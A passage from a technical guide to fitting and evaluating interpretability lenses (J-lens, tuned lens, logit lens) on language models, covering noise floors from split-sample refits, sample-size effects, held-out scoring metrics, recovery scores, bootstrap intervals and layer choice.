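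Scores can stay the same while the map changes, so the map needs a separate test. The simplest is split-sample agreement, which means fitting two lenses on disjoint samples of the same corpus and measuring how similar their maps are. This shows how much two fits differ because of sampling alone, which is the noise floor for any comparison between lenses.

In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the two lenses fitted on separate samples of 25 documents agreed at a cosine of 0.9870. Suppose each lens vector is the true vector plus a random error, and the two errors are independent and equally large. If $\varepsilon$ is the length of the error relative to the true vector, the expected cosine is about

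$$r=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

With $r=0.9870$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.115, so each vector has an error roughly 11% as long as the vector itself. When documents are independent, $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to their number. Using $m$ times as many documents therefore raises the agreement to

$$r_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

For $m=2$ this is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a full test from its two halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to measure how reproducibly irrelevant context changes language models' answers. For Olmo, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.9935 between lenses fitted on 50 documents each, and the general version predicts 0.9997 for 1,000 documents each. Heavy-tailed Jacobians would slow this improvement, so the predictions need checking against real refits.

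The release also compares lenses from checkpoints 1,814 training steps apart, late in training when the model had converged. Their cosine was 0.9735. This is lower than 0.9870, so it is tempting to conclude that the model changed. But part of the gap from 1 is sampling error. *The Illusion of Robustness* gives the standard correction for two noisy measurements with independent errors, which says that the observed similarity is the true similarity $\rho$ times a factor for the noise:

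$$r_{\text{obs}}=\rho\,\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If both checkpoints' lenses have a split-sample agreement of 0.9870, the corrected similarity is $0.9735/0.9870=0.9863$, and about half of the apparent change is noise. But if both lenses were fitted on the same 25 documents, their errors would be similar and partly cancel. The correction would then be too large, and most of the apparent change could be real. The model card does not specify which documents were used for each checkpoint.

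The Olmo release treats 0.9735 as a second noise floor because ordinary training produces that cosine after the model has stopped changing much. A cosine above the first floor, 0.9870, is not evidence of drift. A cosine between the two floors may reflect a measurable change, but no more than a converged model undergoes. Claiming that a stage of training reshaped the map requires a cosine clearly below 0.9735, though how far below is unclear because each floor comes from a single comparison with no error bar.

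It is also unclear whether the pass-through was subtracted before these cosines were computed. If it wasn't, the part of the map that depends on the layers is noisier than you would expect from a cosine of 0.9870.

The floor also changes with depth. The release stores only layer 20 of 32 for each checkpoint, and results from another model suggest that earlier layers need more text. Wang and Reid studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. They computed exact Jacobians at one random position in each of 200 WikiText prompts. The average cosine between two prompts' Jacobians was only 0.033 at layer 0, rising to 0.161 by layer 32 and 0.537 by layer 56.

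If we treat these cosines as the agreement for a sample of one, the formula above predicts the agreement between larger averages. Two averages, each over 25 such Jacobians, would agree at about 0.46 at layer 0, 0.83 at layer 32 and 0.97 at layer 56. With 1,000 Jacobians each, they would agree at about 0.97, 0.995 and 0.999. A real fit uses many positions per prompt and includes effects on later tokens, so its values will differ. But the differences between layers are a good reason to measure agreement at every layer a claim depends on.

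Sample size also affects the length of the map, because errors that have not averaged out add length. A small sample therefore tends to produce a longer average Jacobian, relative to a typical single one, than a large sample does. Wang and Reid discount an older ratio based on 32 samples for this reason. The lengths of two maps are comparable only if both maps were fitted on samples of the same size.

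High agreement between two lenses rules out one source of error, the choice of documents within a corpus. The lenses can still agree almost perfectly if both have the wrong target layer or were fitted on an unsuitable corpus.

### Sample size and settings in a vision model

*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) compares the effect of the sample with the effect of a setting. It uses derivatives from DINOv2-S, a model that turns images into vectors, to measure how different two images look to people. Its lens has no vocabulary and consists of the 64 directions, out of 384, along which a change at an early layer affects the output most. The paper compares two lenses by the overlap of their subspaces, which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.167 for random ones.

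In Saini and colleagues' tests, fitting the lens on fewer images changed it far less than using the wrong target did. Lenses fitted on 10, 25 and 50 images overlapped with the one fitted on all 100 by 0.877, 0.916 and 0.963, respectively. Fits on two disjoint halves, each repeated with two random seeds, overlapped with the full fit by 0.935 to 0.963. Changing the target from the final output to the next layer reduced the overlap to 0.510.

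The effect on performance was similarly uneven. With 10 images, the correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.913, averaged over two development sets, but with the changed target it fell to 0.88. So a lens can change noticeably, from an overlap of 1 to 0.877, without performing any worse on the task people use it for.

These exact numbers shouldn't be applied to language models. The vision lens squares each Jacobian before averaging, so effects in opposite directions add up, whereas in a J-lens they cancel. That probably makes the vision lens more stable. The overlap measure also weights all 64 directions equally, while a claim about a language model may depend on the vector for one word.

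One result does apply more widely, at least in form. Saini and colleagues estimate their matrix from random combinations of outputs, much like the shortcut in one of the Qwen2.5-7B fits. With $n$ independent inputs and $P$ random combinations per input, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{V_{\text{content}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{probe}}}{nP}$$

The first term comes from the choice of inputs and the second from the random combinations. Adding combinations reduces only the second term, but adding inputs reduces both. If two lenses fitted with this shortcut disagree, refitting on the same text with new random combinations shows how much of the disagreement the shortcut caused.

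### Why a tuned lens needs more text

A tuned lens can overfit the corpus it is fitted on. For Pythia-2.8B, the map at each layer has $2560^2+2560$, or about 6.6 million, trainable parameters. The optimiser changes them in whatever way lowers the loss on that corpus, including ways that don't work on other text. A J-lens also has errors from its sample, but it can't overfit in this way because no optimiser adjusts it to improve a score.

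Overfitting is easy to detect in a tuned lens because you can calculate its loss on any text. If the loss keeps falling on the fitting corpus but levels off or rises on held-out text, the lens is fitting patterns specific to that corpus. The remedy is to use more text or stop fitting earlier.

A low loss on held-out text from the same corpus does not rule out a dependence on the corpus's word frequencies. Suppose an early activation says nothing useful about the model's final prediction, so the lens has to output one fixed distribution $q$ everywhere. Writing $\bar p$ for the model's average prediction over the fitting corpus and $H$ for entropy, the loss is

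$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)\big]=-\sum_w \bar p(w)\log q(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(p_t)\big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is smallest when $q=\bar p$. The best such lens therefore outputs the average prediction, which for a good model is close to how often each word occurs in the corpus. The constant $b_\ell$ can produce most of this output regardless of the activation, and apparently does in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. A tuned lens fitted on Python would then tend to show "return" and "self" at early layers, and one fitted on novels would tend to show "said". Masking frequent words is a way to test for this effect in a tuned lens. A J-lens has no constant term.

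In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained lenses on the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. They used GPT-2 Small and fitted the lenses on text from Book Corpus. They suspected that the choice of text strongly affects what a lens learns, but did not test this. They planned to match the text to the model's training data. When a prompt asked the model to correct "The apple are red", the top 50 tokens for one head were mostly punctuation and words like "and", "a" and "of". A lens that defaults to frequent words would produce a list like this, but an accurate lens might too if the head contributes little to that sentence.

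Belrose and colleagues trained the original tuned lens on 65.5 million tokens, far more than any J-lens described so far and 512 times the J-lens default. They evaluated the lenses on 16.4 million tokens from a separate slice of the validation data. They trained with momentum, a falling learning rate, gradients clipped to a norm of 1, and a weight decay of 0.001. When they kept the model's last layer inside the lens, they lowered the starting learning rate from 1.0 to 0.25. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. These settings are from 2023 and suit models of up to 20 billion parameters, so they are a starting point for newer models.

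Neither GPT-2 nor BLOOM had public validation data, so Belrose and colleagues used the Pile for both. BLOOM is multilingual and the Pile is mostly English. A good result on the Pile therefore shows little about how well BLOOM's lens works in other languages.

Their test of the LLaMA and Vicuna lenses on conversations has a similar gap. Both lenses were fitted on RedPajama, a general pretraining corpus, so the test varied the model but not the fitting text. Finding out whether dialogue needs its own fitting corpus would require a third lens, fitted on conversations.

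### A procedure

The checks fit into one sequence, and most of the computation goes into the final lens anyway.

1. **Run a pilot.** Fit 10 to 25 prompts and record the size of each prompt's Jacobian, to see whether one prompt dominates. Try the position rule with and without the opening tokens. For a tuned lens, plot the loss on the fitting text and on held-out text.

2. **Refit on disjoint samples.** Divide the corpus into at least four batches with no documents in common and fit a lens on each. Four batches give six pairs, so the noise floor comes with a range. Compare the lenses layer by layer, with the pass-through subtracted, and calculate the result the claim depends on separately for each batch. For a J-lens, the average of the four maps, weighted by their prompt counts, is the final lens, so this step costs almost nothing extra. Tuned lenses need a separate final fit.

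3. **Fit a second corpus.** Keep the checkpoint, target layer, positions, prompt count and length the same, and change only the kind of text. Then divide the similarity between the two corpora's lenses by $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their split-sample agreements. For example, if the agreements are 0.99 and 0.98 and the lenses match at 0.93, the corrected similarity is 0.944. The remaining gap comes from the kind of text, and more prompts won't close it.

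4. **Stop by a rule set in advance.** One reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the text changes the result by less than a quarter of the claimed effect, and disjoint refits also differ by less than that. The fraction is a matter of judgement, but it shouldn't change once the results are in.

The two Pythia lenses can stand in for two refits to illustrate such a rule, although they differ in more than their sample. On multi-step questions, the new J-lens leads the logit lens by 0.174. The two fits differ by only 0.004, well below a quarter of that lead (0.044), so the claim that the J-lens is better passes easily. On poetry, the lead is 0.045 and the fits differ by 0.015, which is more than a quarter of the lead (0.011), so the claim fails. It needs more fits or more poems before anyone relies on the size of the lead.

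## Scoring the lens on held-out material

A lens that barely changes between refits can still give a poor readout of the model, so it also needs a score on held-out text, meaning text not used to fit it or choose its settings. Researchers use several scores, and the lens that does best on one can do worst on another.

### Agreement with the model's output

Most scores compare the lens's word distribution with the model's final one. As before, $p_t$ is the final distribution at position $t$ and $q_{\ell,t}$ is the lens's at layer $\ell$. The word that actually comes next is $x_{t+1}$, and a bar marks an average over all positions.

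$$\begin{aligned}
\text{KL divergence:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_w p_t(w)\log_2\frac{p_t(w)}{q_{\ell,t}(w)}\Big]\\
\text{top-word agreement:}\quad & \Pr\Big[\arg\max_w q_{\ell,t}(w)=\arg\max_w p_t(w)\Big]\\
\text{perplexity:}\quad & 2^{-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q_{\ell,t}(x_{t+1})]}\\
\text{entropy:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_w q_{\ell,t}(w)\log_2 q_{\ell,t}(w)\Big]\\
\text{bias:}\quad & \sum_w \bar p(w)\log_2\frac{\bar p(w)}{\bar q_\ell(w)}
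\end{aligned}$$

If the model is certain of "red" and the lens gives "red" a probability of 1/8, the KL divergence at that position is 3 bits. A lens can rank every word correctly and still have a high divergence because its probabilities are too flat or too sharp. Training a tuned lens corrects this, but fitting a J-lens does not. Top-word agreement doesn't depend on confidence, so it helps to report it alongside KL divergence, though it counts a near-tie as a complete miss.

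Perplexity measures how well the lens predicts the text, which differs slightly from how well it matches the model. If the text followed the model's distribution exactly, the logarithm of the perplexity would equal the model's own entropy plus the KL divergence. Real text doesn't, and where the model is wrong about the next word, a lens that reproduces the mistake gets a worse perplexity than one that doesn't. This matters little when comparing two lenses on one model. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, with less variation between independently trained models.

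Entropy measures only confidence. A lens that gives "the" a probability of 1 everywhere has an entropy of zero and is useless.

A lens can have no bias and still be useless, for example if it outputs the model's average prediction at every position. A large bias is more informative because KL divergence is convex, which means the bias can never exceed the average KL divergence. The logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B, so its average KL divergence from the model's output is at least that large. Bias also makes trends across layers harder to interpret. If a word's probability rises with depth, the model may be gathering evidence for it, or the lens may underestimate that word's probability less at later layers.

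### Explained variance

Another option is to leave out the vocabulary and ask how well the map predicts the target activation. With $\hat h_{L,t}$ for the prediction and $\bar h_L$ for the average target activation, the explained variance is

$$R^2_\ell=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{L,t}-\hat h_{L,t}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{L,t}-\bar h_L\|^2}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. Before scoring a J-lens, one has to estimate a scale and a constant term on the fitting text, because the map has no constant term and its scale depends on how the code sums over positions.

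Variance is a poor guide to what matters, though. Belrose and colleagues report that two outlier dimensions dominate the covariance of Pythia 12B's activations from layer 4 onward. A map that predicts those two dimensions well can score highly even if it loses almost everything else.

A J-lens can also have an explained variance near zero without being wrong. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example that has two directions. The first always pushes later layers the same way, while the effect of the second reverses between contexts and cancels out of the average, so the J-lens contains only the first. If activations have variance $\beta$ along the first direction and 1 along the second, the J-lens direction captures this share of the variance:

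$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.01$, that is about 1%. The two directions have equally strong effects, so the lens also explains about 1% of the variance in the target activation, even though it describes the consistent effect exactly. Explained variance is therefore suitable for claims about how closely a linear map approximates the later layers, but it is weak evidence of whether a readout shows the right words.

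### Working out a recovery score

The recovery score needs prompts with labels. For each prompt, someone writes down the intermediate concept that the model should have to work out, and picks one position to read. The program then finds the concept's rank in the lens's word list at every layer and keeps the best rank, $r$. A concept passes at $k$ if $r\le k$. The score is the area under this pass rate for $k$ from 1 to 100, plotted against $\log_{10}k$ and divided by 2 so that the maximum is 1. One concept contributes

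$$s(r)=\frac{2-\log_{10} r}{2}\quad\text{for } 1\le r\le 100,\qquad s(r)=0\quad\text{for } r>100$$

For rank 4, $\log_{10}4=0.602$, so the contribution is $1.398/2=0.70$. Rank 1 gives 1, rank 10 gives 0.50, rank 40 gives 0.20 and rank 100 gives 0. Halving the rank always adds 0.15, so moving from rank 2 to rank 1 counts as much as moving from 80 to 40.

Suppose there are three prompts. The first has one concept, which ranks 900th, 40th, 4th and 12th at four layers, so its best rank is 4 and it contributes 0.70. The second has two concepts with best ranks of 1 and 40, which average 0.60. The third has one concept whose best rank is 250, so it contributes 0. The recovery score is $(0.70+0.60+0)/3=0.43$. We average within each prompt before averaging across prompts so that prompts with many concepts don't dominate the score. Pooling the four concepts would give 0.47.

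Wang and Reid calculate the area with trapezoids between whole values of $k$, which gives slightly higher scores at low ranks. Rank 2 contributes 0.92 instead of 0.85, and rank 4 contributes 0.73. By rank 40 the difference is negligible. Scores from two programs are therefore comparable only if both calculate the area the same way.

Very different results can produce the same average. Pythia-2.8B's J-lens scored 0.470 on multi-step questions, which could mean that every concept's best rank is about 11, or that 47% of the concepts rank first and the others never reach the top 100. Also reporting the pass rates at 1 and 10 would distinguish these cases.

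Taking the best rank over all layers also raises the score expected by chance. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random ranking puts a given word in the top 100 with a probability of 0.002. Over 31 independent layers, this grows to about 0.06, for an expected score of roughly 0.013. Real layers resemble each other, so the true chance level is probably lower, but 0.013 is a useful reference. On the association task, Pythia's J-lens scored 0.008 and the logit lens 0.001, so the J-lens did better, but both lenses found almost nothing.

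### Concepts the score leaves out

A J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a word that the tokeniser splits. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues saw "black" where the concept was blackmail, and "phot" where it was photosynthesis. A person can guess the whole word, but a program that accepted "black" as a match for blackmail would also accept it in a text about paint.

The usual solution is to score only single-token concepts and report how many there are. Wang and Reid try each concept with and without a leading space, in lower case and capitalised, and keep the forms that are a single token. With Mamba-2's tokeniser, this covers 394 of 428 concepts in the multilingual task and every listed concept in the other five. Even when every listed concept is covered, some prompts can have been excluded before the count. The association task has 102 prompts but only 92 listed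 concepts, so at least ten prompts seem to have been dropped.

The concepts left out because they have no single token are not a random sample, since tokenisers tend to split long, rare and non-English words. But coverage limits how much they could change the score. If each concept counts equally, a lens that scores $s$ on the share $c$ of concepts with a single token would score between $cs$ and $cs+(1-c)$ on all of them. For example, with a score of 0.40 at 92% coverage, the score on all concepts could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.45. When two models have different tokenisers, a fair comparison uses only the concepts that are single tokens in both.

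### Three lenses on six tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues score the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on both kinds of measure. For output agreement, they report KL divergence, top-word agreement and entropy at each layer. The tuned lens agrees best with the model's output at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens agrees worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

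The order is nearly reversed on recovery. The J-lens scores highest on all six tasks. Its lead over the logit lens is modest on multi-step questions and association, and substantial on the multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo tasks. The tuned lens comes last and recovers almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two tasks, the token after the readout position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

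Wang and Reid ran the same six tasks on other models and replicated only part of this result. On Pythia, the J-lens again beat both other lenses on all six tasks, but the tuned lens beat the logit lens on five. On multi-step questions, for example, the tuned lens scored 0.353 and the logit lens scored 0.296. The finding that the tuned lens comes last may therefore be specific to the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, or to how they trained their tuned lenses.

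On Mamba-2, the recurrent model, the J-lens on the residual stream beat the logit lens on only three tasks:

| Task | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 |

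On Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, the J-lens beat the logit lens on just one. Anyone using a J-lens on a new model should score it against the logit lens on that model, which takes little extra work because the logit lens needs no fitting.

### Is poor output agreement a problem?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor agreement with the model's output as "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the computation leading to it, and their intervention experiments also favour the J-lens. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a protocol for comparing how models register danger in a prompt, takes the same view. It treats the J-lens distribution as content that the model could put into words later, and warns against reading it as a next-token prediction.

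The main test in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* was whether each lens recovers the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens lost at all 11 layers. This test measures output agreement, on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses. It leaves open whether the J-lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2, so the failed replication may be less damaging than it looks.

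The people who invented the J-lens also wrote the recovery tasks, so the tasks may favour it. The tasks exclude the output by design, so a lens that fills its top places with guesses at the output loses points. This explains only part of the tuned lens's deficit. If ten guesses at the output push a concept from rank 1 to rank 11, the concept still contributes 0.48 to the score. The tuned lens scores near zero on poetry and association, which requires most concepts to be near or beyond rank 100. The Mamba-2 and Nemotron results also suggest that the tasks don't automatically favour the J-lens.

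The sceptic's better argument is that giving up output agreement removes an easy external check. Anyone can calculate output agreement on any text, without labels and without deciding which concepts the lens should find. If we expect a good J-lens to disagree with the output, disagreement can't show that a lens is bad. Recovery scores can, but they depend on which prompts, concepts and positions are chosen. Gurnee and colleagues have published their prompts, so others can inspect those choices. Wang and Reid, working outside Anthropic, tested the method on new models but reused the same tasks, so their results don't show whether the tasks are representative.

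Tests are more informative when the labels come from a source other than the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the J-lens readout at the start of a model's reply predicts that the model will emit a particular marker. It reports the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reply with the marker scores higher than one without it, so chance is 0.5. With an extended word list, the AUC was 0.821 (95% interval 0.790 to 0.851) on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It was 0.777 and 0.657 on two other benchmarks and near chance on a fourth. The readout labelled as Anthropic's had a median AUC of 0.531 across the four. Both readouts use the J-lens, so much of the result depends on how people turn its word list into a score.

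Some papers, including Wang and Reid's, also call the recovery score an AUC. Readers can easily mistake it for a classifier's AUC and take a respectable recovery score of 0.5 to mean chance performance.

Poor agreement with the model's output shouldn't disqualify the J-lens, but it leaves the J-lens with less initial evidence in its favour than a tuned lens has. Its users have to supply the missing evidence with labelled tests, preferably including some that the method's inventors didn't write.

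### Which score a claim needs

A claim about when a model settles on its prediction requires a lens with good output agreement. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) applied the logit lens to five Qwen and Llama models on 500 true-or-false questions. The median KL divergence fell below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) only in the last one to three layers of each model. The models may settle late, or the logit lens may be unable to read their answers earlier. If a tuned lens reached the same threshold at an earlier layer on held-out questions, the second explanation would be right for the layers in between. A lens with poor output agreement, such as a J-lens, would make any model appear to settle late.

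Even then, a tuned lens can predict an answer before the model has worked it out. Unless other evidence supports more, the claim should therefore be about when the answer becomes predictable from the activation.

The right measure for a claim about unspoken intermediate steps is how well the lens recovers concepts that someone labelled before seeing the readout. The labels need to come first because the top ten words at 30 layers and 100 positions make 30,000 entries, and a person who looks through them for a plausible story will usually find one. A concept chosen this way ranks well because it was picked from the top words.

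Claiming that the lens detects a hidden state in individual conversations requires testing whether it classifies labelled cases correctly, with the word list, layers and threshold fixed in advance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes one such preregistered test. It applied a released J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model, using cases labelled by whether the model had silently followed a hint.

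Any claim that a word becomes more likely with depth should appear with the lens's bias. If the lens's average distribution also shifts toward that word on unrelated text, the rise is weak evidence of anything specific to the prompt.

### Splitting by document

Text within a document repeats names, topics and whole phrases. A random split of tokens may put token 500 of a document in the fitting set and token 501, which has almost identical context, in the test set. A tuned lens with millions of parameters per layer could then learn that document's vocabulary and score better on the test set than it would on new documents.

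Each document should go entirely into either the fitting set or the scoring set, after duplicates are removed and before the text is cut into chunks. Belrose and colleagues joined documents before cutting them, but they used separate slices for fitting and scoring, so any overlap should be limited to a document at the boundary. For labelled prompts, it makes sense to split by the underlying fact, so that ten rewordings of a question about Mars all go into the same set.

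It is best to divide the material into three parts, one for fitting the lens, one for choosing its settings and one for calculating the final score. With only two parts, people tend to use the test set to pick the layers and the word list, so it is no longer held out.

### What "held-out" means for a J-lens

A J-lens has no gap between training and test loss to monitor, because the fits are, in the words of the model card *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, Monte Carlo averages. But people still choose the target layer, the positions and the averaging method, and these choices can overfit. The best score among several candidates is usually partly luck, so the chosen candidate's final score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose it. The ten versions that Gurnee and colleagues compared scored similarly, so luck can't have added much there.

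The average also minimises a loss implicitly, even though no optimiser is involved. If $J^{(p)}$ is the Jacobian for prompt $p$, the mean is the single matrix with the smallest expected squared distance to all of them. One can measure that distance on new documents. With $J$ for the true mean and $\hat J$ for the fitted one,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^{(\text{new})}-\hat J\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|J^{(\text{new})}-J\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat J-J\|^2$$

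The first term on the right measures how much texts differ from one another, and fitting on more text doesn't reduce it. The second is the sampling error. A large distance on new text therefore means that one average matrix describes individual texts poorly, not necessarily that the matrix was fitted badly.

Some releases instead report how much the running average was still changing when the fit stopped. For the DeepSeek lens fitted on 40 prompts, solarkyle reports a final relative change of about 0.05. If that is the change from one prompt to the next, the lens could still be much more than 5% away from its final value. Prompt $n$ moves the average by only $1/n$ of the distance between the average and that prompt's Jacobian, so a change of 0.05 at $n=40$ means that the last Jacobian was about $40\times0.05=2$ times the average's length away from it. If that prompt is typical, the error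 of the average is about $2/\sqrt{40}=0.32$ of its length, and two such lenses fitted on separate prompts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. With more prompts, the change would shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The readout still needs to be scored even when two lenses' maps agree well. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens between layers 38 and 58 (of 100), the cosine between the two lenses' word vectors rose to about 0.7, but their top words still rarely matched.

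### Intervals and repeated fits

A test set of a million tokens may come from only a few hundred documents, and tokens from one document tend to be easy or hard together. An interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. If each cluster has $m$ observations with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $N$ observations are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The standard remedy is to resample whole prompts or documents. Each resample draws as many prompts as there are in the test set, with replacement, and keeps every observation from each drawn prompt. The score is recalculated on about a thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A comparison of two lenses should score both on the same resampled prompts each time and form the interval from the differences between their scores. A prompt that is hard for one lens is usually hard for the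 other, and pairing the scores removes this shared variation.

This matters most for small task sets. Since a prompt's recovery score lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most about 0.5. With the 55 prompts in the order-of-operations task, the 95% interval around one lens's score could be as wide as ±0.13. Counting wins across tasks is no more reliable. Wang and Reid call one lens better if it scores higher on a majority of the six tasks, though they say these counts don't show that every difference is significant. If two lenses were equally good and the tasks independent, each would have a 34% chance of winning at least four. The chance of a given lens winning all six, as the J-lens did on Pythia, would be under 2%.

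Chlenski and colleagues give an example of a sound but limited check. They study when measurements on an open model can support claims about a closed one, and in part of this work they compare models layer by layer through the logit lens. In an appendix, they test whether the choice of lens affects the result. They train tuned lenses on a separate subset of BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages, and compare them with the logit lens on the same 100 held-out prompts. They remove each of the prompts' 569 segments in turn and measure how the answer changes. They compute intervals from 1,000 resamples of whole prompts.

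Resampling prompts rather than individual segments matters here. With 5.7 segments per prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between segments from the same prompt, the 569 segments carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, so an interval that ignored the clustering would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. Another analysis in the same appendix, covering 2,105 segments from 500 prompts, resamples individual segments, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

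Chlenski and colleagues found no sign that the choice of lens matters much for their results, and they call this check exploratory. It used one seed, a sparse set of depths and a different training budget for each model. The held-out prompts have the same format as the fitting prompts, so the check covers new questions but not new kinds of text. It also provides no evidence about intermediate concepts, because it measures whether models agree with one another about true-or-false answers.

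The single seed matters because resampling prompts doesn't measure how much the score would change with another fit. The seed determines which text a tuned lens is trained on and in what order, while for a J-lens it usually determines only which documents enter the average. The remedy for both is to fit the lens several times, score every fit on the same held-out prompts, and report the spread between fits next to the interval over prompts. If one lens leads another by 0.03 and refits of the same lens differ by 0.04, the lead could disappear with another seed, however many prompts are in the test set.

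## Choosing which layers to read

Each layer has its own map, so a lens's score depends on which layers people read and how they combine them. A layer policy is a rule for making these choices that researchers fix before they see any results. They need one because lenses fit some layers much better than others, and someone who can pick from dozens of layers afterwards will usually find one that looks good.

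### Why the fit gets worse with distance

On a single prompt, a small change at the source layer passes through every layer up to the target, so the Jacobian from source to target is the product of those layers' Jacobians. Each layer's Jacobian depends on the text, so the product varies more from prompt to prompt when there are more layers between source and target, and more of it cancels out in the J-lens's average.

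Wang and Reid measured this loss in their study of looped models. They divided each matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by $\sqrt d$, so that the identity matrix has a value of 1. In Ouro, the averaged matrix had a value of 1.24 one layer before the target, close to the 1.3 to 1.5 for individual prompts. More than one 48-layer loop before the target, its value was only 0.13 to 0.3.

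At layers further from the output, a tuned lens also has to approximate more nonlinear layers with one affine map. At the earliest layers, the map's output may be mostly its constant term.

### The average derivative and the regression slope

How well can an averaged Jacobian describe the later layers? Yan and colleagues answer this by comparing it with the best linear predictor. Let $h$ be an activation with mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and probability density $p$, and let $f(h)$ be the target activation, averaged over the current and later positions. The affine map that predicts $f(h)$ with the smallest squared error has the slope

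$$W^*=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

Stein's identity connects this slope to the average derivative. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to the density, provided that $f$ doesn't grow too fast:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right]=\int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh=-\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh=-\mathbb{E}\left[f_i\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_j}\right]$$

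For a Gaussian, the gradient of $\log p$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1}=W^*$$

With Gaussian activations, the average Jacobian would therefore be the best possible slope, but two errors would remain in practice. One is curvature, because no straight line can follow a curved function:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)]-W^*(h-\mu)\big\|^2$$

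The other arises because real activations aren't Gaussian, which leaves a gap between the two slopes, $D=W^*-\mathbb{E}[J_f]$.

Yan and colleagues add the two errors to get an "overall bias", $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2+\|D\|_F^2$. This adds quantities of different kinds. The curvature term is a squared distance between target activations, while $\|D\|_F^2$ is a squared difference between slopes, which measure the change in the target per unit of change in the source. Measuring source activations in units ten times smaller would divide $\|D\|_F^2$ by 100 and leave the curvature term as it was. The correct sum weights the slope gap by how much the activations vary:

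$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)]-\mathbb{E}[J_f](h-\mu)\big\|^2=\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2+\mathrm{tr}(D\Sigma D^\top)$$

There is no cross term, because the error of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with $h$.

For example, suppose $h$ has one coordinate, uniform between −1 and 1, and $f(h)=h^3$. The average derivative is 1 and the best slope is 0.6. The curvature term is 0.023 and the weighted slope gap is 0.053, which add up to the true squared error of 0.076. Without the weighting, the sum would be 0.183, more than twice the true error.

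On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both terms shrink as the source layer approaches the target. This supports the view that fit generally improves with depth, but the sum of the two terms doesn't measure the size of the lens's error. The lens also omits the constant term, which adds an error of $\|\mathbb{E}[f(h)]-\mathbb{E}[J_f]\mu\|^2$.

The proof also assumes that the target depends only on $h$. In a transformer, the target depends on activations at other positions too, which the derivative holds fixed. Those activations come from the same text and tend to vary with $h$, so the regression slope for $h$ includes part of their effect. The slope could therefore differ from the average derivative even if every activation were Gaussian.

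### What survives a long distance

Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, and Wang and Reid find readable content from about layer 24, 39 layers before the last. At that distance, the lens's top word matched the model's only 2% of the time, and the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual target activations was 0.19.

Yet the same map still preserved a specific concept. Wang and Reid used the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...", in which the model has to identify Italy without seeing the word. "Italy" still ranked at the top after the map had carried the activation across all 39 layers. They attribute this to averaging, which cancels most directions but keeps the few that have a similar effect on every prompt. They say the directions for nameable concepts are often among these.

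A better overall match doesn't guarantee that a concept survives, either. Between the second and third loops of Ouro, the cosine was higher, at 0.31 to 0.45, but "Italy" was lost. Ouro's training makes the end of each loop readable as output, so the next loop has to convert that state into its own internal format. A linear map apparently can't reproduce this conversion.

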